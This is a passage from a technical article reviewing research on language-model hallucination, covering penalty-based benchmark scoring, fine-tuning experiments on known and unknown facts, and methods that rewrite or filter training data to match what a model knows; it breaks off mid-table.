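Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of scoring. The other, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know".

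*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, gives an example from the SimpleQA test. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

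The remedy they propose is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1, and to keep abstention at 0. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

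| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected score, *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school and university entrance exams use them. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the questions of the main benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, because the many accuracy-based benchmarks would still reward guessing. They also argue that web search will not solve the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing useful and accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when that happens.

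In the 2026 paper, researchers tested how scoring affects whether a simple method for reducing hallucination appears useful. They gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model wrote two independent answers, then gave the first if it judged them consistent and abstained if it did not. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method beat the unmodified models at every error penalty. With no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

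The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scoring can make a useful method look harmful. It doesn't test whether developers would produce more reliable models if the benchmarks changed. OpenAI says in its post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

### What the rule does for half-known facts

The threshold rule can improve a model's answers about half-known facts only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy near *t*. Otherwise, the model will abstain on the wrong questions. This is a different kind of calibration from the one in the lower bound. A model that always abstains on unseen birthdays is miscalibrated in the lower bound's sense, because it no longer states birthdays as often as its source text does.

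Suppose a model answers 100 half-known questions and gets 60 right, and the threshold is 0.75. The effect of the rule depends on how the model's confidence is distributed:

| Confidence before applying the rule | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 on 50 answers (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 45 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 on every answer | 60 | 40 | 0 | −60 |

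In the first case, the model's confidence is accurate but the same for every question, so the rule withholds all 60 correct answers along with the 40 errors. In the second, the model can tell which of its answers are more likely to be correct, and the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 40% to 10%. In the third, the model is overconfident, so the rule withholds nothing. The number of correct answers doesn't rise in any of these cases, because the rule only decides which answers to withhold. Reinforcement learning can use the same score as a reward, but to improve on these results it would have to change the model's answers or its confidence.

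Even in the second case, five confident errors remain. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would remove them, but it would also remove the 45 correct answers the model gives with the same confidence. If the model is as confident that Belmopan is the capital of Toledo District as it is about capitals it knows well, no threshold can separate the wrong answer from the right ones.

Kalai and colleagues found strong overconfidence in current models on SimpleQA. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, although the models were instructed to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong. The researchers did not sort the questions by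 how well each model knew the answers, so the errors may involve both half-known facts and facts the models had never learned.

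## Controlled experiments on fine-tuning with known and unknown facts

To find out which errors retraining removes, researchers must first establish what the model knows. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues used SLiCK to sort about 82,000 questions into the four levels, based on how well PaLM 2-S knew the answers. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the questions and answers and tested it on others. If the model failed a test question it could answer beforehand, the fine-tuning caused the error.

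### New facts at the expense of old ones

Every training set in the experiment had 6,142 examples, and the researchers varied the share of Unknown examples. They removed training examples that overlapped with the test questions. The fine-tuned models answered every question, so fewer errors always meant more correct answers.

The models learned Unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. When half the examples were Unknown, accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but only a few of the Unknown ones. The peak came after 5 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training set. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the remaining Unknown examples.

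Each Unknown example replaced a known one, so the lower accuracy might have come from fewer known examples. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, a practice called early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, when the models had learned every example, those trained on Unknown facts did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts.

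A simple equation fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. If half the training set is Unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy for a model that has learned only the known half and 36.4% for one that has learned everything. Measured accuracy was 43.0% with early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is the same 4.2-point drop.

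The model also got worse at seven types of question that were absent from the training data. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places, for instance, can make it less accurate about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for.

### Training on half-known facts

Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one level at a time. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

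| Training examples | All questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Natural mix of levels | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Unknown, 50 epochs | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

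All rows except the last show results with early stopping. Training on MaybeKnown instead of HighlyKnown examples raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions by 9.8 points, which is about 265 more correct answers out of 2,699. It produced only about seven fewer correct answers on the 2,464 HighlyKnown questions.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can improve a model's answers about half-known facts it was not trained on. Both versions answered every question and had the same amount of training, and the researchers had assigned the levels beforehand. However, they compared two fine-tuned versions of one model, so the result doesn't show how much either improved on the base model. The test also used the same 12 types of question as the training data.

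The natural mix did almost as well as MaybeKnown examples alone, so developers may not need to isolate half-known facts. But a model may do worse if they keep only the facts it knows best. A strict filter for unknown claims in real instruction data could cause this problem by also removing half-known ones.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

A model still has to output something when nothing in its parameters favours a particular answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuning teaches it a default for such cases. If the model can't connect an unfamiliar training question to its answer, it can still reduce its training loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. The best such "blind guess" is the single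 distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples:

*P*unf = argmin over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the target answer or reward for unfamiliar example *i*, and *L* is the loss. *P*unf doesn't depend on the question, so the model would give the same distribution of answers to every question it knows nothing about.

The researchers tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They chose unfamiliar training questions whose correct answers were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. Another model, trained on unfamiliar questions with answers spread evenly over all four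 letters, moved towards an even split among all four.

In a second test, using quiz questions from TriviaQA, the researchers replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The resulting model mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly abstained on unfamiliar ones. The labels have to match what the model knows, because another model trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

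Reinforcement learning also set the model's default response to unfamiliar questions. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also earned −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining earned 0, it abstained.

When abstaining earns 0, these rewards work like the threshold rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a threshold of 0.6. A model that follows this rule perfectly would decline a half-known question it gets right 55% of the time. Changing the default can prevent many false statements, but it doesn't supply a missing fact or make a half-known one easier to recall.

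Gekhman and colleagues found that "I don't know" labels also protect against the loss of accuracy from long training. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 epochs as with early stopping, although the share of questions it answered fell by about three percentage points.

The reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning, can also have a bad default. Kang and colleagues trained models to classify answers as correct or incorrect. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the models increasingly classified unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were true. A reward model with this default would reward made-up claims about obscure subjects. The researchers therefore developed "conservative" reward models that avoid overrating unfamiliar claims, and reported that these led to more factual biographies and plot summaries.

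### Separating facts from skills

Another approach is to teach the new facts before teaching the task. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Prereq-Tune. Prereq-Tune uses LoRAs, small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged.

Suppose a training example gives 1987 as the birth year of John Estes, a man absent from the base model's training data. Ordinary SFT would teach the model to produce a plausible year for any unfamiliar name. In Prereq-Tune, a "knowledge LoRA" first learns the facts about Estes from many paraphrased statements. The researchers then freeze this LoRA and train a "skill LoRA" to answer questions or write biographies. Because the knowledge LoRA already supplies the fact, the skill LoRA can learn to retrieve it instead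 of making one up. The researchers then remove the knowledge LoRA, leaving the base model and the skill LoRA.

For long texts, the researchers trained only on invented people or medical subjects. They made several knowledge LoRAs containing different facts about the same person, and trained one skill LoRA to write the biography that matched whichever knowledge LoRA was in use. To check that this worked, they trained two knowledge LoRAs on conflicting facts about new invented people. The question-answering model's answers matched the knowledge LoRA in use about 95% of the time.

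Liu and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and checked the claims in its biographies of real people against Wikipedia. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average accuracy gives approximate counts of right and wrong claims:

| Test biographies and training method | Claims | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All people, ordinary SFT | 20.8 | 32.7% | 6.8 | 14.0 |
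| All people, Prereq-Tune | 16.0 | 45.3% | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Unfamiliar people, ordinary SFT | 17.5 | 16.8% | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Unfamiliar people, Prereq-Tune | 13.6 | 23.0% | 3.1 | 10.5 |

Prereq-Tune reduced wrong claims by about five per biography and increased correct ones by less than 0.5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from claims the model no longer makes. Prereq-Tune was also more accurate than the other methods when the researchers compared models that made similar numbers of claims, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement. The model seems to have become better at choosing what to include. Even so, about 77% of its claims about unfamiliar people were wrong.

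The first training stage was essential. Ordinary SFT on the same invented biographies reached only 15.4% accuracy. The skill also carried over between subjects, since a model trained on medical topics reached 44.1% on biographies.

The gain was much smaller on short factual questions, where the model couldn't improve by leaving out details. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.9%, or about 32 more correct answers out of 2,152. The training data also differed, so omission may not explain the whole difference in gains.

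Liu and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning method of Kang and colleagues and got 33.2% accuracy with 20.9 claims per biography, hardly better than ordinary SFT. They attribute the higher accuracy in the original paper to its model's shorter biographies, which averaged only 2.7 claims.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues treated the problem as one of forgetting. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts.

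Their main remedy is self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, which taught it the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the "teacher". As the model then learned from the full training set, a second term in the loss penalised it for departing from the teacher's predictions:

*L* = *L*task + λ × *L*distill

*L*distill = τ² × average of KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ model's probabilities)

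*L*task is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. The average is over the word positions in the training examples, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 when they are identical. For example, if the teacher gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1, while the model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, KL is about 0.23. The researchers set the temperature τ to 0.5. A temperature below 1 shifts both sets of probabilities toward their most likely words.

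They also tried training only the attention layers, which almost stops the model from learning new facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT, all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none included | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop from the peak to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style rather than new facts. According to the paper's appendix, training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, but this conflicts with the 93.1% in the paper's results.

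Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked less well. The best of four methods that limit parameter changes reached 83.4%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, held-out accuracy was 85% to 86% after ordinary SFT and about 95% after self-distillation.

### The test on real instruction data

To test the remedies on less artificial data, Kaplan and colleagues trained the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below the peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 points below with attention-only training.

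The size of these differences depends heavily on the baseline. All three drops are measured from a peak of 86.9%, which ordinary SFT reached after three epochs. Stopping ordinary SFT there would have left it more accurate than either remedy was at the end. From the start of each run to its end, accuracy changed by −2.6 points for ordinary SFT, +3.1 for self-distillation and +4.3 for attention-only training.

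The test had only 229 questions, so the drops correspond to about 17, 4 and 2 questions. The remedies probably prevent some forgetting on real data, but this test shows only roughly how much. Self-distillation didn't make the model noticeably worse at following instructions. A judge model preferred its responses to reference responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training. Repeated tests of the same model varied by one or two points.

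### Names that resemble real ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. SFT might teach a general habit of answering without a basis, as Gekhman and colleagues suggested. The model might run out of room for facts. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To separate these explanations, the researchers taught the model invented place names and their countries. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 for the codes. If a general habit or a lack of room were the cause, the two drops should have been similar.

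They then made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two parts of a realistic name with pieces of code. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting after 10,000 new facts |
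|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that interference matters, at least for questions about which country a place is in. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of familiar facts, whereas Kang and colleagues studied what a model does with unfamiliar questions, so this evidence doesn't refute Kang and colleagues. Fine-tuning may well cause both problems. Interference might also explain why the damage in the earlier experiment spread to new types of question, if the names in those questions resembled names in the training data, but nobody has tested this.

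### Why weakly held facts go first

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has an internal representation *k*, called its key, and each possible answer has a vector *u*. The memory is a matrix *W*, the sum of *u* *k*ᵀ over all stored facts. The score of answer *y* for subject *x* is *u*ᵧᵀ*W* *k*ₓ, and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

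Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes *W*, which changes the scores for Milan in proportion to the overlap ρ between the two names' keys (their cosine similarity if the keys have length 1). Since these keys are similar, Greece's score for Milan also rises. Learning that a random code is in Greece would raise Greece's score for that code just as much, but it would have little effect on Milan's scores because the code's key overlaps little with Milan's.

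Whether the model forgets Milan's country also depends on the margin *m*, the lead of the right answer's score over the next best before fine-tuning:

probability of forgetting ≈ *g*(*m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)))

The function *g* decreases as the value in brackets increases. η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and *d* is the number of dimensions in a key. *S* is the sum of ρ² over all the new facts. Ten thousand new facts with an overlap of 0.1 give *S* = 100, as do a million with an overlap of 0.01, so a few similar names can do as much damage as many dissimilar ones.

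To see the effect of the margin, suppose that new facts change the difference between two scores by a normally distributed amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If Italy leads Greece by 4, the chance that Greece overtakes it is about 2%. If Italy leads by only 1, the chance is about 31%.

The formula relies on approximations and on assumptions that the experiments violate, for instance that every new fact has a different answer. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which facts the model will forget more readily, not how many it will forget. The formula also applies only to facts with a positive margin, which are those the model gets right before fine-tuning.

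### The effect on half-known facts

MaybeKnown facts probably have thin margins under many prompts, so the formula suggests that fine-tuning should damage them more than HighlyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues excluded MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts from their main experiments, but an appendix gives approximate accuracies on these groups for the small model:

| Test facts | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Self-distillation | SFT on known facts only |
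|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 93% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| MaybeKnown | 64% | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 15–17% | 14% | 13% | 4–5% |

As expected, the model lost more points on MaybeKnown facts (21) than on HighlyKnown ones (13) after ordinary SFT. The two larger models showed the same pattern, losing 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11 to 12 on HighlyKnown ones. The researchers didn't measure the margins of individual facts, so the results are consistent with the formula but don't test it directly.

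Self-distillation prevented most of the loss in accuracy. Out of 100 MaybeKnown questions, the small model got 36 wrong before fine-tuning, 57 after ordinary SFT and 42 after self-distillation. The larger models' accuracy on MaybeKnown facts was 63% and 68% before fine-tuning and 62% to 65% after self-distillation.

On this evidence, self-distillation prevents most of the new errors about half-known facts that fine-tuning would otherwise cause, but the results don't show that it removes existing errors. The paper's definition of hallucination can obscure this because it covers only questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A model could have no hallucinations by this definition and still get 36 of the 100 questions wrong.

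The WeaklyKnown results are less favourable. Self-distillation did no better than ordinary SFT, and training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy from about 16% to less than 5%. Interference from new facts can't explain this drop, since the training data contained none. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on firmly known facts makes faintly known ones harder to retrieve. Gekhman and colleagues also found lower accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions after training on HighlyKnown facts (9.0%) than after training on MaybeKnown ones (12.1%), although the difference was smaller.

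### Wrong countries and wrong details

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about subtle errors. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues marked short answers right or wrong, and Liu and colleagues counted false claims without separating wrong details from inventions. But the forgotten facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments concern real places and works. If a model that used to place Milan in Italy now places it in Greece, that is a subtle factual error.

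Another experiment suggests that much of the damage takes this form. Kaplan and colleagues restricted the self-distillation penalty to the 76 words or word pieces to which the teacher assigned the highest probabilities at each position. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to about 3, as it did with the full penalty. When they chose 76 at random instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points. Protecting old facts therefore seems to depend on preserving how the model ranks plausible answers, such as Italy above Greece. The researchers did not classify the wrong answers, so the share that were near misses is unknown.

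## Rewriting and filtering training data to fit what a model knows

A human-written response in real instruction data may contain a dozen claims, of which the base model knows only ten. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore sort individual claims instead of whole examples. They split each response into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and call an example knowledge-aligned if the base model knows every claim in it.

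Nobody can observe directly what a model knows, so each method of producing knowledge-aligned data has to estimate it in some way.

### Training on the model's own answers

One approach is to let the base model write the training responses. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) chose this approach in *FLAME* after a pilot experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies for training, either from memory or with retrieved documents. The documents raised the share of correct claims in the biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. But a model fine-tuned on these more accurate biographies got only 35.7% of its own claims right, compared with 37.9% for a model fine-tuned on the biographies written from memory.

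Preference tuning made the damage much worse when Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own. Accuracy fell to 23.5%, and wrong claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography. When they built the pairs only from the model's own biographies and trained it to prefer the more accurate one in each pair, accuracy rose to 41.6%.

FLAME applies this finding to general instructions. A model first classifies each instruction by whether the response needs facts, as a history of coffee does and a story about a pig on the moon doesn't. FLAME keeps the human responses to instructions that need no facts. For the others, it shows the base model five similar instructions with human responses, samples ten responses from it and trains on those. The preference tuning that follows adds pairs of the model's most and least accurate responses to the same factual instruction.

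With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, FLAME's fine-tuning produced 19.9 correct and 19.5 wrong claims per biography, compared with 21.1 and 26.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. After preference tuning, FLAME produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims, compared with 24.6 and 35.0 for ordinary training. The finished FLAME model gave slightly more correct claims and clearly fewer wrong ones, but preference tuning had lengthened its biographies and added an average of nine wrong claims to each.

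### Cutting uncertain claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human response and remove the claims about which the base model is most uncertain. Their method, UNIT-cut, examines the likeliest alternatives to each word in a claim. A second model judges whether each alternative would preserve the meaning, contradict it or change the subject. The score for a word is

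CCP = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

and the uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its words' scores.

Suppose a training response says that a footballer joined his club in 1986. After the words "he joined the club in", the base model gives 1986 a probability of 0.3, 1987 a probability of 0.2 and 1985 a probability of 0.1. It also gives 0.2 to "the", which might begin "the summer" and so doesn't contradict 1986. The score for the year is 0.3 divided by the three years' total of 0.6, or 0.5. If all the other words score 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.5. The measure can detect a half-known date because the model spreads its probability over neighbouring years.

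UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model rewrites each response from its remaining claims. If a response has no claims left, an apology replaces it. Because the cutoff is relative, the method removes about a quarter of the claims whether the base model's knowledge covers most of the data or very little of it.

Wu and colleagues tested UNIT-cut on two models with eight data mixtures each, and it raised accuracy in all 16 cases. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) trained on the full set of long answers to specialist questions, UNIT-cut raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 50.2% to 70.5%. For Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters), it raised the share from 49.6% to 54.4%. A judge model told to ignore factual accuracy rated Llama's answers less informative in every case, while the results for Qwen were mixed.

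A variant called UNIT-ref keeps the full response and adds a list of its uncertain claims, to teach the model to flag doubtful claims in its own answers. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left unflagged. Random flagging would score 50%, and the trained models scored between 49% and 55%. Even the best possible threshold on the uncertainty measure would have scored only 57% to 66%. Many false claims are therefore no more uncertain than true ones, at least by this measure.

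### Checking or probing each claim

Becker and colleagues propose two further methods. In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes a response, as in FLAME, and then expands it. GPT-4o-mini splits the expanded text into claims, checks them against Wikipedia and writes a new response from the supported ones, or a refusal if too few remain. This removes the false claims that FLAME leaves in the training data. But a fact counts as known if the base model states it just once, so a fact it gets right in one attempt out of three can still pass.

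Recall Rewrite starts from the human response and tests whether the base model can recall each claim. GPT-5-mini writes five differently worded questions about the claim, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5-mini then judges whether each answer confirms the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. The claim counts as known if it meets both conditions:

questions with at least one confirming answer ≥ 2

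questions with at least one contradicting answer ≤ 2

The test requires two confirmations in case a question gives away its answer, and allows two contradictions because a vague question can have several valid answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. Claims that need no stored facts, such as logical steps, always stay.

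One human-written response put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model gave 27% in all ten answers, which is dark matter's share of all matter and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore removed the true figure from the response. This stops the training data from contradicting what the model has stored, but it doesn't correct the model's confident error.

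### Half-known claims in an all-or-nothing test

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they treat knowledge as all or nothing, with no category for half-known facts. What happens to a half-known claim depends on how the model fails. Suppose each answer is right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the claim passes is then very different if wrong answers contradict it than if they are merely unrelated:

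| Chance that an answer is right | Passes if wrong answers contradict | Passes if wrong answers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.1% | 59% |
| 50% | 10% | 98% |
| 80% | 75% | over 99.9% |

The test will usually remove a claim about a capital if the model's answers alternate between two cities, but keep it if they alternate between the right city and a vague remark. The test can also remove facts that the model knows well. One response included the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the ten answers gave the right year, but the questions also asked for the city, and the test removed the claim because three answers named the wrong one.

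Removing half-known claims may do some harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on MaybeKnown facts improved answers to other half-known questions more than training on HighlyKnown facts did. Becker and colleagues varied the strictness of their test while keeping the number of refusals in the training data at 100. The strictest version kept 53.6% of the fact-dependent claims, and the default kept 79.4%. The strictest version did better on biographies, where 49.8% of claims were supported instead of 43.9% and the total number of supported claims was slightly higher. It did slightly worse on descriptions of more varied subjects. Becker and colleagues did not sort the test facts by how well the base model knew them, so the effect on half-known facts remains unclear.

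### Right and wrong claims per answer

To compare the methods, Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen 3 base model on different versions of the same 3,468 conversation openings from the Open Assistant dataset. They tested the resulting models on 500 biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and on 500 descriptions from WildHalu, a set of real subjects from fields such as computing, finance and geography. About half of the WildHalu subjects have no Wikipedia page. An automatic pipeline split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia or search results. The counts exclude claims that this evidence neither confirmed nor refuted.

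Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Dividing the claims by the number of answers gives a clearer picture:

| Training data | Biographies refused | Right per biography | Wrong per biography | WildHalu refused | Right per description | Wrong per description |
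|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 10.2 | 18.1 | 2 | 16.2 | 4.9 |
| FLAME | 6 | 10.3 | 19.9 | 6 | 16.0 | 5.9 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 0 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 1 | 15.7 | 3.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 55 | 13.8 | 2.6 |

FLAME did not help here, although it had helped the much larger Llama 2. Becker and colleagues point out that FLAME trains the model on its own false claims. They reproduced only FLAME's fine-tuning stage, not its preference tuning.

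Recall Rewrite seems to more than halve the wrong claims per biography without reducing the correct ones, but its average covers only the 248 people for whom the model gave a description. UNIT-cut led to almost no refusals, so its average covers nearly the same people as the average for the original training data. It left the number of correct claims unchanged and reduced wrong ones by about a third in biographies and a quarter in WildHalu descriptions. UNIT-cut's result is better evidence of improvement than Recall Rewrite's higher percentage.

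The gap between the methods looks even larger on FActScore, another of the paper's measures, because it counts a refusal as a fully correct answer. Recall Rewrite raised the biography result on this measure from 34.1% to 76.4%. Becker and colleagues caution that the increase reflects a more conservative policy, not better answers at equal coverage.

### The same subjects

The people whom the Recall Rewrite model refused to describe were mostly those about whom the ordinary model was wrong. The ordinary model wrote biographies for 248 of the 252, and in 224 of these, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest, and 21 of the 22 claims were false. Becker and colleagues also counted the claims about subjects that both models described. Subtracting these from the totals gives approximate figures for the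 people described only by the ordinary model:

| Subjects | Right, ordinary | Wrong, ordinary | Right, Recall Rewrite | Wrong, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 people described by both models | 14.7 | 15.6 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| 248 people described only by the ordinary model | 5.7 | 20.7 | none | none |
| 444 WildHalu subjects described by both | 17.1 | 4.5 | 13.8 | 2.6 |

Among the people both models described, the share of correct claims rose from 48.5% to 56.3%. That accounts for about 8 points of the 20-point improvement, and the other 12 come from leaving out harder subjects. In total, Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 wrong claims from the biographies, about 5,100 of them through refusals.

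After Recall Rewrite, the biographies that the model did write were also shorter. On average, they had 4.4 fewer right claims and 7.6 fewer wrong ones, so wrong claims made up 63% of the net reduction. Deleting claims at random would have made that share about 51%. In the WildHalu descriptions, the share was 37%, compared with 21% for random deletion. The model became better at choosing what to state, but there is no sign that it recalled more facts overall.

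The WildHalu descriptions are closer to a test of subtle errors, because about four-fifths of the ordinary model's claims about the shared subjects were already right. In one description, the ordinary model dated the construction of Berlin's Brandenburg Gate to 1788–1793 and wrongly connected the monument with the Peace of Westphalia. The Recall Rewrite model corrected the subtle error in the dates, giving 1788–1791, and omitted the false claim about the treaty.

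In another answer, the ordinary model described Monocle3, a program for analysing cell data, as a brain implant, while the Recall Rewrite model described it correctly. But the Recall Rewrite model made 15 false claims about the Pokémon character Glaceon, compared with the ordinary model's 4, because it invented details of the character's appearance. Across the 444 shared subjects, the Recall Rewrite model made fewer false claims on 265 and more on 78. These counts don't separate wrong details from fabrications, so the fall from 4.5 to 2.6 wrong claims only suggests that subtle errors also fell.

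### Length and vagueness

A shorter description can be more accurate because the model includes only the best-known facts. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested for this effect in 2025 by keeping the same number of claims in each training example across different filters. In the method that *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) recommends, a small classifier called a probe uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. The researchers trained the probe on claims about other people that a program had checked against Wikipedia. For biographies by Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

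| Training text | Claims per biography | Supported | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
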